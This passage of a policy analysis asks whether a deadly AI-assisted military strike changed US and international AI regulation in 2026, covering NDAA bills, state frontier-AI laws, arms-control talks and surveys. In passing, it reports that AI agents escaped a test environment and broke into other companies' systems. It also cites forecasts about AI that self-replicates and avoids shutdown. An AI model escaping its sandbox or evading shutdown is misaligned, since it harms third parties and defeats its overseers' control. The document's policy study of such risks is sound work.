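| Schiff | A named commander answerable for each engagement; tests with civilians present | Clearer blame afterwards, if the bill covered software like Maven |
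| Slotkin | Bans on AI nuclear launches, some domestic surveillance, and autonomous killing without human judgement | None, because people approved the strike |
| Gillibrand | Audit records for high-stakes uses; extra human review of uncertain or unusual outputs | Possibly useful, if the software had marked the entry as unusual |
| Kelly, with Subramanyam in the House | Records of targeting decisions; training; a civilian harm office required by law | Better evidence for investigators, and perhaps a specialist to ask questions |
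| Kelly and Cotton | A study of how AI affects the skills of military staff | None in the short term |
| Beyer, Barrett and Jacobs | Human oversight of lethal force; a non-AI check of AI-generated targets for five years | Probably none, because the school was most likely already on a target list |

The last bill looks most like a response to Minab, since it would make commanders confirm each AI-generated target with a source that does not use AI. To catch the mistake at Minab, the rule would also have had to require recent evidence, because the old database entry was itself a source that did not use AI. A planner who had checked Maven's proposal against that entry would have found that they agreed.

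Most of the bills rely on human judgement as the main safeguard. Just Security points out that none of them fully defines it or specifies how much time and information a person needs to exercise it. An officer approving hundreds of recommendations a day could meet a requirement for human approval without examining any of them closely.

The bills also omit several of Minab's reported causes. None addresses the pace of operations, although American and Israeli forces struck 17,000 targets in 40 days. The six Senate bills do not systematically require an assessment of civilian harm before the military deploys an AI system, or a review after a strike in which AI contributed to civilian deaths. They focus mostly on the final decision to use force, but the error at Minab began years earlier, in the intelligence file.

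### What the two NDAA texts contain

Separate bills on military AI rarely become law, so their sponsors tried to get their proposals into the NDAA, which Congress treats as must-pass every year. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its version 18 to 9 in June. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the committee's Republican majority accepted a text based mainly on the Coons-Reed bill, with substantial parts of Kelly's.

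The Senate text would require that operators be able to supervise a system, intervene and stop it. Systems would need fail-safes that allow manual control, and would have to record the data and logic behind each choice of target. Staff would train to question and override the software's output. The text would also forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

The committee left out Gillibrand's ban on using AI to select targets for nuclear weapons, and its protections against domestic surveillance are less specific than those in other Democratic bills. But it adopted Slotkin's three prohibitions without the waiver that her bill would have given the defense secretary for autonomous weapons. It also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, so the committee was trying to regulate military AI without slowing its spread.

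The incident repository could be the most useful provision for studying warning shots. The Pentagon would have to record system failures, unintended behaviour and near-misses, even when nobody died. NORAD kept no such record of its equipment faults before June 1980. The repository might not include Minab, because if Maven worked as designed and passed on an old entry, officials could say that no AI system had failed.

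The House text is shorter and gives the Pentagon more discretion, but it covers targeting software more explicitly. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, the Pentagon would have to write rules for AI systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force. These include systems for planning operations, developing targets and choosing weapons, a description that fits Maven. Bryan Clark, a defence analyst at the Hudson Institute, called this a "big change", because Directive 3000.09 has so far been about weapons.

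| Subject | Senate committee text | House text |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Writes its review process into law, with more detail | Orders the Pentagon to update it within a year |
| AI that helps choose targets | Covered, with two tiers of risk | Covered, including planning and choice of weapons |
| Human control | Defines what commanders must be able to do | Tells the Pentagon to write the requirements |
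| Testing | Realistic conditions, including attempts to interfere with the system | Tells the Pentagon to write the requirements |
| Incidents | Repository that includes near-misses | Reporting programme for incidents and vulnerabilities |

Even the stricter Senate version would depend on the Pentagon's capacity to carry it out. The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation would test AI systems, but Liang notes that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. A testing requirement could end up with as little practical effect as the legal requirement for a civilian protection centre.

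The published comparisons show no level 4 rule on frontier AI in either text. Basumallik and colleagues thought the bill might instead include another attempt to override state AI laws, which would broadly loosen AI regulation.

### Where the bill stood in December

On 22 July the House passed its bill, H.R. 8800, by 216 votes to 212. Lee (2026), in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, reports that most Democrats voted against it because of the Iran war, and that Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate's version a week earlier for the same reason. Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House committee, argued that voting for any defence measure meant "de facto supporting this war". House Republicans also arranged to attach a voter identification bill that Senate Republican leaders did not have the votes to pass.

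Kelly voted against the Senate bill in committee even though it contained his AI amendment, citing the bill's cost and Trump's decision to go to war without Congress. The war may therefore have delayed rules on military AI more than the strike on the school advanced them.

The Senate was slow to take the bill up again. In mid-October, Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, still compared the full House's bill with S. 4784 (Senate Appropriations Committee, *DEFENSE, 2027*), which only a Senate committee had approved. A week later, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) urged legislators to include strong safeguards in the final bill. On 12 November, Ioanes (2026) reported in *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill* that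 Democrats were trying to remove a section on developing weapons technology with Israel.

By 5 December there was no public record of a Senate vote or a compromise text. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* listed the House bill and its amendments but no agreement with the Senate. So every provision described above was still a proposal. Congress often finishes the NDAA in December, but if it doesn't finish before its term ends in early January 2027, both bills lapse and the next Congress has to start again.

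The final bill is most likely to include the subjects that appear in both texts, which are incident reporting, human responsibility and some control over AI that recommends targets. Just Security wrote in July that at least some of the safeguards were highly likely to become law by the end of the year. The Senate's long delay came after that, but vetoes of the NDAA are rare and both parties have supported parts of the AI text.

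### Minab or Anthropic?

The timing of the debate in Congress does not show whether Minab caused it, because the Anthropic dispute happened at nearly the same time. On 9 January, seven weeks before the strike, Hegseth ordered that companies selling AI to the Pentagon accept "any lawful use" of their models. He wrote in his memo that "speed wins" and that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", that is, of AI systems not doing what people intend.

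Anthropic kept its limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon labelled it a supply chain risk and signed a contract with its competitor OpenAI. The missiles hit the school during this dispute, and the Senate bills followed two to three months later. Either the dispute or the strike could have prompted the bills.

The bills fit the Anthropic dispute much better than they fit Minab. Slotkin's bill consists almost entirely of three prohibitions, two of which concern the uses that Anthropic had refused to allow. The third, on nuclear launches, goes back to a bipartisan proposal from 2023. A law inspired by Minab would more likely have dealt with old data, target vetting and the speed of the campaign, which the Senate bills barely address.

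People who followed the legislation gave Minab little or no role in explaining it. Liang, writing for the Arms Control Association, attributes the Senate's interest to unease about the administration's AI policies, citing the January order, the Anthropic dispute and the June memorandum, and does not mention Minab. Axios gives the raid that captured Maduro and the Anthropic dispute as the background to the House members' bill, and the sponsors it quotes talk about machines deciding to kill, not about the school. Small Wars Journal mentions the strike only as one of several recent events that had drawn attention to military AI. The findings in the bills and the sponsors' speeches would be better evidence of motive than press coverage, which has limited space and tends to favour a familiar story.

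Congress had also been increasing its oversight of military AI for years before the strike. The NDAA for fiscal year 2024 required briefings on changes to Directive 3000.09, and the fiscal 2025 law required annual reports on lethal autonomous weapons. The fiscal 2026 law, passed in December 2025, required the Pentagon to notify Congress whenever it waived the directive's review. It also ordered the Pentagon to set up a committee on advanced AI, including artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most kinds of thinking), and to report on the risks of advanced AI by 31 January 2027. This order is closer to the concerns of AI safety researchers than any of the changes after Minab, and it became law two months before the strike.

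Minab may have had more influence on the House text. The House committee approved its extension to target planning on 5 June, soon after a campaign in which planners had used such software on an enormous scale, and Clark linked the provision to AI-assisted strike planning in Iran. The wider use of AI in the war could explain the extension even if the school strike played no part. Still, a mistaken strike that killed more than 150 people would have made it easier to argue that rules should cover planning software as well as weapons.

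The connection between the accident and AI became more explicit later. Law360's *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations* reports that Democratic lawmakers told defence officials that the Pentagon had put adopting AI ahead of governing it, and that this might have led to faulty operations. The September hearing that Oliverio covered raised the related problem that people may approve AI-assisted decisions without really controlling them. The letter and the hearing put pressure on the Pentagon, but neither changes its rules by itself.

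Bloomberg's report that named overreliance on AI as one cause of the strike may have come too late to shape the bills. It appeared in September, after the House had voted. When the committees wrote their texts, most reporting blamed an old database, and the early suspicion of Claude had weakened. A senator drafting a bill in May could respond to an open dispute about AI, but officials were explaining the school strike as an intelligence failure.

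On this evidence, the Senate committee would probably have written much the same text if the missiles had missed the school. It seems less likely that it would have done so without the Anthropic dispute, although nobody died in that dispute. The company had publicly set two specific limits and the Pentagon had rejected them, so legislators could turn the disagreement directly into law. The outcome at Minab was terrible, but there was no agreed cause for legislators to address. Negotiators of the final NDAA could still add rules on outdated intelligence or the pace of targeting, and the Pentagon's unpublished review would be the best evidence for such rules.

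## Whether AI safety law and international talks responded in 2026

The NDAA deals with military AI, so a level 4 response to Minab would have to appear in rules for frontier models or in agreements between governments on general AI. Many people proposed such measures in 2026, but the reasons they gave had little to do with war.

### What advocates of AI safety law cited

On 28 July employees of the largest AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the*, reported 1,224 signatures, and Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the signatories included senior executives. They warned that leading companies believe they "could be close to automating AI research", and that nobody can predict how much this would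 speed up progress. According to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026), they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They wanted the ability to slow down if necessary, not an immediate slowdown.

A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, had left a test environment and broken into other companies' systems. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He said it had forced OpenAI to pause training its models, and later said that the industry might have to pace development. More than a thousand people at rival companies probably needed more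 than a week to agree on a text, so the incident may have added signatures to the letter without prompting it.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay from September, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) gives two main reasons for wanting to slow down. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second is the agents' behaviour in the incident. He acknowledges that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal, but argues that more capable agents with similar faults could have caused a catastrophe.

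Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), outlines a federal law. Frontier developers would have to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. The law would also limit how fast companies could use AI to improve AI. In the introduction, Amodei discusses cyberattacks, biological weapons and losing control of a model.

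In June he had called for regulation in an essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, using a new model's ability to attack computer systems as his leading example of why it was needed. The Decoder noted that he also considered fully autonomous drone armies in the essay, which presents the state as both a protector and a possible tyrant. That concern is about governments deliberately using military AI, and better software checks on targets would not address it.

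Amodei's omission of Minab from his argument is weak evidence that the strike did not influence him, however, because Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon and the early suspicion of Claude gave him good reasons to leave it out either way. The employees' letter is better evidence because its signatories came from several companies and most of them had no such connection to the strike.

Illinois passed the year's most concrete level 4 measure, SB 315, which the governor signed in July. The law firm Morrison Foerster described it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. It builds on laws in California and New York that require developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Both states passed their laws before the missiles hit the school, so state legislation had begun, and had enough support to continue, without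 a military accident.

In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to the magazine Reason, the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than people) and systems with listed "precursor" traits. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. In November Casar gave priority to a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI, which is also the main concern of the employees' letter. A bill's provisions are only indirect evidence of its sponsors' motives, but these provisions depend on how capable a system is, so an old database entry inside Maven would not trigger them.

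The Minab strike killed more than 150 people and led to repairs at levels 1 and 2. An incident that injured nobody persuaded the head of a leading AI company to call for a slowdown, and Amodei notes that a White House accord later advocated outside evaluators across the industry. The responses most likely differed because the incident without injuries, unlike Minab, showed agents doing something close to what AI safety researchers had predicted. The agents pursued a goal in ways their developers had not asked for, and the same kind of model was on sale to the public.

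The incident has not yet produced a law, and most of the people who cited it had worried about AI for years. It counts as a warning shot, by definition, only to the extent that it changed what companies or governments did. OpenAI's pause in training and Anthropic's decision to admit outside evaluators are such changes, though both are voluntary.

### Military exemptions in AI law

Civilian AI law did not cover most military systems, so it gave legislators limited means of responding to Minab. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 does not apply to AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is a public body or a private contractor. According to the preamble, this is because national security is the responsibility of member states and public international law is a more appropriate framework for regulating lethal force.

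The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened its AI convention for signature in 2024. The convention is the first binding international treaty on AI, but it does not cover national defence. Countries also need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, although those activities must still comply with international law.

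American state laws achieve much the same result by regulating developers. California's SB 53, for example, requires large developers to plan for catastrophic risks. The law counts a risk as catastrophic only if it involves a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Minab was well above the threshold for deaths, but an incident must also involve one of a few specific dangers, such as help with making biological weapons, a serious crime committed by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes its developer's control.

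In the country's first frontier AI law, California's legislators also excluded lawful federal government activity from the definition of catastrophic risk, along with harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. No official has said publicly that Claude contributed to the choice of the school. So on the known facts, the deadliest American targeting mistake in decades would probably not have counted as a catastrophic risk.

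These exemptions have a reasonable basis, since civilian regulators lack the clearances and expertise to judge an air campaign, and a state government cannot tell the US Navy how to choose targets. But they make the narrow response the easier one, because the officials who write civilian AI rules do not normally receive evidence from military accidents.

### How an accident could still reach civilian law

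The exemptions depend on what a system is for, but companies sell the same underlying model for many purposes. The EU's law applies to any system that a company markets for both military and civilian uses, although the army's own use of it remains exempt. A fault that a navy discovered in a general-purpose model could therefore matter to European regulators if the civilian version had it too.

In the hypothetical ferry accident, the legal response would depend heavily on the kind of fault. If the drone's image-recognition model mislabelled the ferry, no civilian regulator would have an obvious reason to get involved. If a general-purpose model disobeyed its instructions, its developer might have to report the event under California's law, which covers losses of control that cause deaths. The developer would have 15 days to report after discovering the incident, but the navy holds the logs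 and may never tell the developer. Lawyers could also argue at length over whether the law's exemption for lawful federal activity applies.

Stronger disclosure rules would help only with the part of a military accident that developers can see. Anthropic's framework for federal law, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, proposes that frontier developers publish regular reports on their overall risks and engage independent evaluators. An evaluator who can question a developer's staff might learn of a fault that first appeared in military use, but would still have no right to see a classified network.

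Employees could be another route from a military accident to action on AI safety. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* describes how, during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, nearly a thousand employees urged their companies to resist military pressure to loosen limits on AI. OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to take over the arrangement that Anthropic had refused. So people who build commercial models already pay attention to how armed forces use them, and staff at some of the same companies signed the July letter. But the first letter was about domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, while the July letter was about automated research. Neither campaign began in response to a mistaken strike, and Minab did not bring them together.

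### The Geneva conference

The international law that EU legislators had in mind for lethal force is still mostly general. It requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants, whatever weapons they use. For more than ten years, diplomats have discussed specific rules for autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The treaty has 128 member states and separate protocols on weapons such as blinding lasers. The CCW's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva in November 2026, nearly nine months after Minab.

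By the middle of the week, 98 countries supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But the CCW works by consensus, which in practice gives every member a veto. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces how the key sentence changed during the conference.

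| When | What delegates would agree to do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same, with weaker alternatives in brackets, such as "consider and formulate" for "negotiate" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mostly restate existing law |
| Saturday, about 2 a.m. | Negotiate an "instrument" that includes prohibitions and restrictions |
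| Saturday, by 3:30 a.m. | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions |

A group of government experts will work on the text in 2027 and 2028, and governments will then decide whether it should be binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms and that Russia considered existing law sufficient. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference defended the result as a significant step forward. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, regretted the lack of a clear mandate. Three days later, its president told the UN Security Council that no weapon or technology should put fighting "beyond the limits of human control" (Spoljaric, *ICRC president*, 2026).

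This should not count as a failed response to Minab, because governments had scheduled the conference and the experts' report to it well before the strike, and Russia relied on arguments from a paper it had submitted in 2024. Neither Løvold nor JURIST mentions the school in explaining the outcome. Success would not have been good evidence of a response either, since the seven countries that led the push were asking for what campaigners had wanted for years.

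A treaty on autonomous weapons might not have covered the strike anyway, because people approved the attack. Campaigners are trying to widen the subject beyond autonomous weapons. Nicole van Rooijen, director of Stop Killer Robots, referred to "AI in the targeting cycle" when she criticised the outcome, a phrase that would include software like Maven. Even so, a protocol on both autonomous weapons and AI used in targeting would be at level 3.

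The campaigners could leave the CCW. Governments went outside it after similar deadlocks to negotiate the treaties banning landmines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008), and Løvold thinks countries serious about AI weapons will now have to do the same. The United States and Russia joined neither treaty. A separate agreement could still make autonomous weapons less respectable, but it would not bind the armed forces most likely to have the next accident.

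### Summits and statements on human control

Governments have also held three summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), where they can endorse non-binding principles. The Netherlands hosted the first in 2023, and the United States and China supported its call to action. At the second, in Seoul in 2024, about 60 countries endorsed a "blueprint for action", but China did not. The third took place in A Coruña, Spain, in early February 2026. Only 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed its declaration, and the United States and China did not.

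The third summit ended about three weeks before the Minab strike, so the strike cannot explain its result. In March 2026, the summits were the only forum for seeking an agreement on military AI, and they were a weak one because the two leading AI powers had just declined to endorse the process.

The most notable agreement between those two powers dates from November 2024, when President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and agreed that countries should develop military AI prudently. The nuclear part is at level 3 because it covers a whole category of military decisions rather than a particular system. It is a political statement with no inspections, and no accident preceded it. It was easy to agree to because the leaders gave up an option that neither country had publicly wanted.

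Xi and Trump went somewhat further in Washington in September 2026. The Chinese account of the meeting affirmed that "AI must be kept under human control", without limiting this to nuclear weapons (quoted in Lonergan, 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*). The two governments also agreed to hold regular talks on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House calls these "SI incidents", for "super intelligence". This is Trump's preferred term for AI in general (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

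The incident channel seems closer to level 2 on the four-level scale than to level 4, though it fits neither exactly. It covers AI in general, as a level 4 measure would, but it only gives the two governments a way to talk, as the 1963 hotline did. Lonergan points out that it has no verification or enforcement and would not restrain either country's AI development.

Nobody involved is on record as connecting the channel to Minab. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who proposed it, said the two leading AI powers needed more transparency (Sedensky, 2026, *Bessent*, Associated Press). The agreement followed weeks of calls for stricter regulation, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, and Amodei welcomed it in his November essay. Trump had rejected calls to slow AI development because he thought a slowdown would help China catch up.

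The strike also did not reveal a danger that the United States and China share, since China could do nothing about an old entry in an American database. AI agents that break into computer systems are a more obvious subject for a joint channel, because they could cross borders within minutes.

### Proposals for agreements on autonomous incidents

Specialists had proposed agreements on military AI years before the strike. The best-known proposals appeared in *AI and International Stability*, a 2021 paper for the Center for a New American Security by Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who later oversaw the 2023 update of Directive 3000.09. One was an international agreement on autonomous incidents, modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement.

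That agreement depended partly on officers signalling their intentions. An uncrewed boat may not react to a signal as a sailor would, and the other side cannot tell whether an aggressive turn was ordered or caused by a software fault. Governments could reduce this uncertainty by agreeing on how autonomous vehicles should behave near each other. Horowitz and Scharre also suggested marking such vehicles, keeping them out of certain areas, and committing to strict human control over nuclear launches, which is close to what Biden and Xi agreed in 2024.

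Other proposals start from commercial AI models. In 2023, OpenAI and researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, held a workshop on how governments and companies could build confidence in each other's AI. Participants proposed measures including crisis hotlines, incident sharing, and joint exercises. These measures resemble the September 2026 channel more closely than the maritime model does.

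At least one kind of ready-made proposal advanced after the strike, though probably for other reasons. The proposal for rules of conduct between autonomous vehicles made no visible progress. The closest official step was a planned memorandum on crisis communications between the American and Chinese armed forces, which ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported alongside the incident channel. The Chinese statement gave few details, and the published summary does not mention autonomous systems.

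The channel is also unfinished. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that public statements did not explain who would staff the AI channel, what would happen after an alert, or how serious an incident had to be to trigger one. The channel may never open, as the joint warning centre planned for Moscow never did.

The Minab strike involved no encounter between rival machines, so none of these agreements would have prevented it, and it gave governments little reason to adopt them.

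### What nine months of silence can show

The absence of a level 4 response is more informative than it would be in a quiet year, because advocates had finished bills, worried executives and a lot of press attention. In Kingdon's terms, they had solutions ready and needed problems to attach them to. They could have cited a strike that had killed more than 100 children, but the most prominent advocates built their case on other events. They also took up new events quickly. OpenAI disclosed its incident in July, and by September Amodei was using it to justify a national policy.

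An author's silence about Minab is weaker evidence that it had no influence if the author had strong reasons to avoid the subject. In an example with invented figures, someone starts with a 50% belief that Minab influenced a proposal, and the author then gives only other reasons for it. If an author influenced by Minab would name it as a main reason 70% of the time, that belief should fall to about 23%. If the author had strong reasons to avoid the subject and would name it only 20% of the time, the belief should fall only to about 44%. The employees' letter resembles the first case, and Amodei's essays resemble the second.

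Nine months is long enough to rule out a response as fast as the two conventions that followed Chernobyl, but a slower one is still possible. Birkland's two-year period has more than a year left.

Illinois enacted its audit law and the employees published their letter before Bloomberg reported in September that officials partly blamed overreliance on AI. By early December, legislators had known about the officials' view for about ten weeks but still had not seen the Pentagon's review.

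## What surveys, forecasts and crisis exercises suggest

Minab is a single case, and its effects are hard to separate from those of the war and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by describing an imaginary accident, changing one detail at a time, and asking people how they would respond. They have tried versions of this with the public, forecasters and government officials. But respondents aren't bound by their answers to hypothetical questions, and few of the studies concern a mistake by an army's own AI.

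### Whom people blame for a machine's mistake

In *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025) report three survey experiments on a representative sample of Americans. They varied how much a military drone did without its operator and asked whom people blamed when a mistake killed civilians. The more autonomous the drone was, the less people blamed the operator. Autonomy made little difference to how reliable people thought the system was.

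If the same pattern holds for targeting software, people would blame the officer more after a strike like the one on Minab, where humans approved the target, than after a fully autonomous drone hit the same building. Blaming the officer points towards discipline and retraining, which are level 2 responses. If people don't blame the officer, they could blame the machine, its manufacturer or the commander who deployed it, so it is less clear what response they would want.

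Research on civilian accidents suggests that people assign some of the blame to the machine. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) reviews earlier work and reports that most studies find people blame AI more than simpler machines, such as vending machines, but less than humans. They also blame machines that seem highly autonomous more than supervised ones. In the three experiments reported in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018), people often blamed a machine driver about as much as a human driver in a similar role.

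The paper on the car experiments raises the concern that drivers who expect the public to blame the machine might learn not to correct its mistakes. An officer reviewing a target recommended by software could reason the same way, because rejecting a good target would be his own error, while approving a bad one could look like the software's error. If so, blaming the machine could weaken the human checks that most of the bills in Congress rely on.

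Blame can also spread from one machine to others like it. After a self-driving car killed a pedestrian, people vandalised other autonomous vehicles. This was actual behaviour rather than a survey response, but people directed their anger at self-driving cars, not at AI in general.

These experiments provide good evidence of which details of an accident change people's judgements, because respondents are randomly assigned different versions to read. They provide much weaker evidence of how long the change lasts. Respondents usually answer minutes after reading a short description, without hearing a general explain the accident or a senator dispute the explanation.

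### From one accident to AI in general

A military accident could produce level 4 rules only if people saw it as evidence about AI as well as weapons. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) has the best data on how people connect the two subjects. For this paper, the polling company Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people in China, Taiwan, the United States and six European countries in January 2026, the month before the Minab strike.

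Respondents rated six military uses of AI, three involving lethal force and three not. Within each group, the machine either advised a person, acted with a person's involvement, or acted alone. Support was lower for lethal uses and fell as automation increased. In all nine countries, people were least willing to accept a machine that kills without human control.

Jungherr and his co-authors found that believing AI is beneficial in general best predicted support across all six uses, followed by hawkish views on foreign policy. Moral opposition to machines making life-and-death decisions mattered mainly for fully autonomous killing. The researchers suggest that people judge military AI partly by their everyday experience of the technology.

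This is mildly encouraging for anyone who expects a broad response, since people who already connect chatbots with military AI might also connect a military accident with chatbots. But the survey shows only that people who like AI tend to accept its military uses. A broad response would require news of a military disaster to make people start to dislike AI, and a survey taken at one moment cannot show whether it would.

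Jungherr and colleagues found that, after accounting for other attitudes, people who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive of its military uses. They had expected the opposite. They suggest that some respondents see a dangerous technology as one their country must have. A frightening accident might therefore make some people want more military AI, contrary to the simplest version of the warning-shot theory.

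Rosendorf, Smetana, Vranka and Dahlmann came closer to testing the effect of an accident. Their experiment, described in Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, varied what people in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China read about the risk of hitting the wrong target. The information had similar effects in all four countries, and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. So public reactions to a targeting error may not be unique to Americans, although a warning about possible errors is much milder than news of a bombed school.

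None of these experiments tested whether reading about a military accident changes people's views on rules for commercial AI. Researchers could easily adapt the ferry example to test this. One group could read that an image-recognition model had mislabelled the ferry, another that a language model had evaded its instructions, and a third could read nothing about the accident. Researchers could then ask all three groups about reforms at all four levels, and ask again three months later. With 1,000 people in each group, they would usually detect a difference of six or seven percentage points between two groups.

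### Polls on either side of the strike

Pollsters asked Americans about military AI before and after the strike of 28 February 2026, but they asked different questions. *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (Axios, 2025) reported a September survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a non-profit that studies technological competition. ITIF, a Washington think tank, published *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) two days before the strike.

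Two campaign groups published polls in March. Demand Progress released *Voters Strongly Oppose Trump Admin’s Plans to Use AI for Spying, War* (2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation, which favours AI regulation, released full results from about 2,200 people in *AI Military Use Survey topline* (2026).

| Published | Poll | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Gallup, reported by Axios | Developing AI-enabled weapons | 39% support, 48% oppose |
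| 26 February 2026 | ITIF | AI-controlled weapons | 21% would develop and deploy them; 49% would only research them |
| 11 March 2026 | Demand Progress | Whether the government should be able to compel AI companies to give it unrestricted access for military operations | 53% say no |
| March 2026 | Americans for Responsible Innovation | Safeguards against AI for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons | 66% say yes, 18% no, 16% not sure |

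Gallup asked only about development, while ITIF also asked about deployment and offered research as a middle option, so the first two rows do not show a fall in support from 39% to 21%. Both polls came out before the Minab strike, so it could not have caused the difference.

Many Americans were already worried about military AI. In the ITIF poll, 54% were very concerned about AI making errors in high-stakes military situations with no human to intervene, including 61% of Democrats and 51% of Republicans. Rocco's *New Poll* reports that 75% of people surveyed in March for Americans for Responsible Innovation agreed that decisions to use lethal force should involve meaningful human judgement. The two polls asked different questions, so the difference between their results doesn't measure the effect of Minab.

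The March polls also came soon after the Anthropic dispute. The safeguards question combined the two uses Anthropic had refused to allow, so a respondent who cared only about surveillance could answer yes. Demand Progress asked about the government's power over AI companies, which was the other half of the dispute. Even with identical questions in January and March, pollsters would have struggled to separate the effect of the school strike on opinion from the effect of an argument about the same technology in the same weeks.

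Quinnipiac University's poll of 30 March (2026), which found more concern than excitement about AI, came somewhat closer to a repeated measurement because it reused some questions from April 2025. But the questions it identified as repeated are about what people use AI tools for, such as researching topics they are curious about. The January Ipsos survey in nine countries would be a better baseline. If Ipsos asked the same six questions again, researchers could see whether opinion had moved further in the United States than elsewhere, though they would still have to allow for the effects of the war.

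The Gallup results also suggest that support for restraint may be fragile, because Americans' views of AI weapons changed once they imagined another country developing them. After an accident, a defence secretary who opposed new limits would very likely bring up China, and a poll that never mentions China cannot measure how many people would then change their minds. Majority support also does not guarantee a law. Two-thirds of Americans wanted safeguards in March, but in early December the relevant provisions were still in an unfinished defence bill.

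### What would change forecasters' minds

Polls measure what people want, but a warning shot is also supposed to change what they believe about a larger danger. The Forecasting Research Institute studied this in April and May 2023 with 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. Eleven were sceptics, including nine superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events. The other 11 were experts concerned about AI. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned expert 31.

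*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports how likely sceptics and concerned experts thought an existential catastrophe from AI was by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. After extensive discussion, the median sceptic's estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned expert's fell from 25% to 20%.

Participants also estimated how likely a catastrophe would be if certain other events happened by 2030. They spent about ten minutes on most of these questions and about an hour on a few. Three of the questions are directly relevant to warning shots.

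| Event by 2030 | Sceptics' chance that it happens | Sceptics' risk of catastrophe if it does | Concerned experts' risk if it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes more than 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage within three days | 3% | 0.25% (ten minutes) | 32% (ten minutes) |
| AI causes a disaster with at least 10,000 deaths or $1 billion of damage, then within three years another with at least 100,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage | 0.2% to 0.25% | 0.32% (ten minutes); 1.3% (one hour) | 37% (ten minutes); 17% (one hour) |
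| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 1% | 0.25% (ten minutes); 1.0% (one hour) | 20% (ten minutes); 25% (one hour) |

One online summary of the study attaches one of the sceptics' forecasts to the wrong question. It reports that they would move only from 0.10% to 0.25% after AI had killed 100,000 people or done $10 billion of damage, but to about 1% if evaluators found a model that could replicate and avoid shutdown, which makes demonstrated capability look about four times as persuasive as mass death. The 0.25% is actually for a single disaster with more than 10,000 deaths. It was also made in ten minutes, whereas the 1% forecast took an hour.

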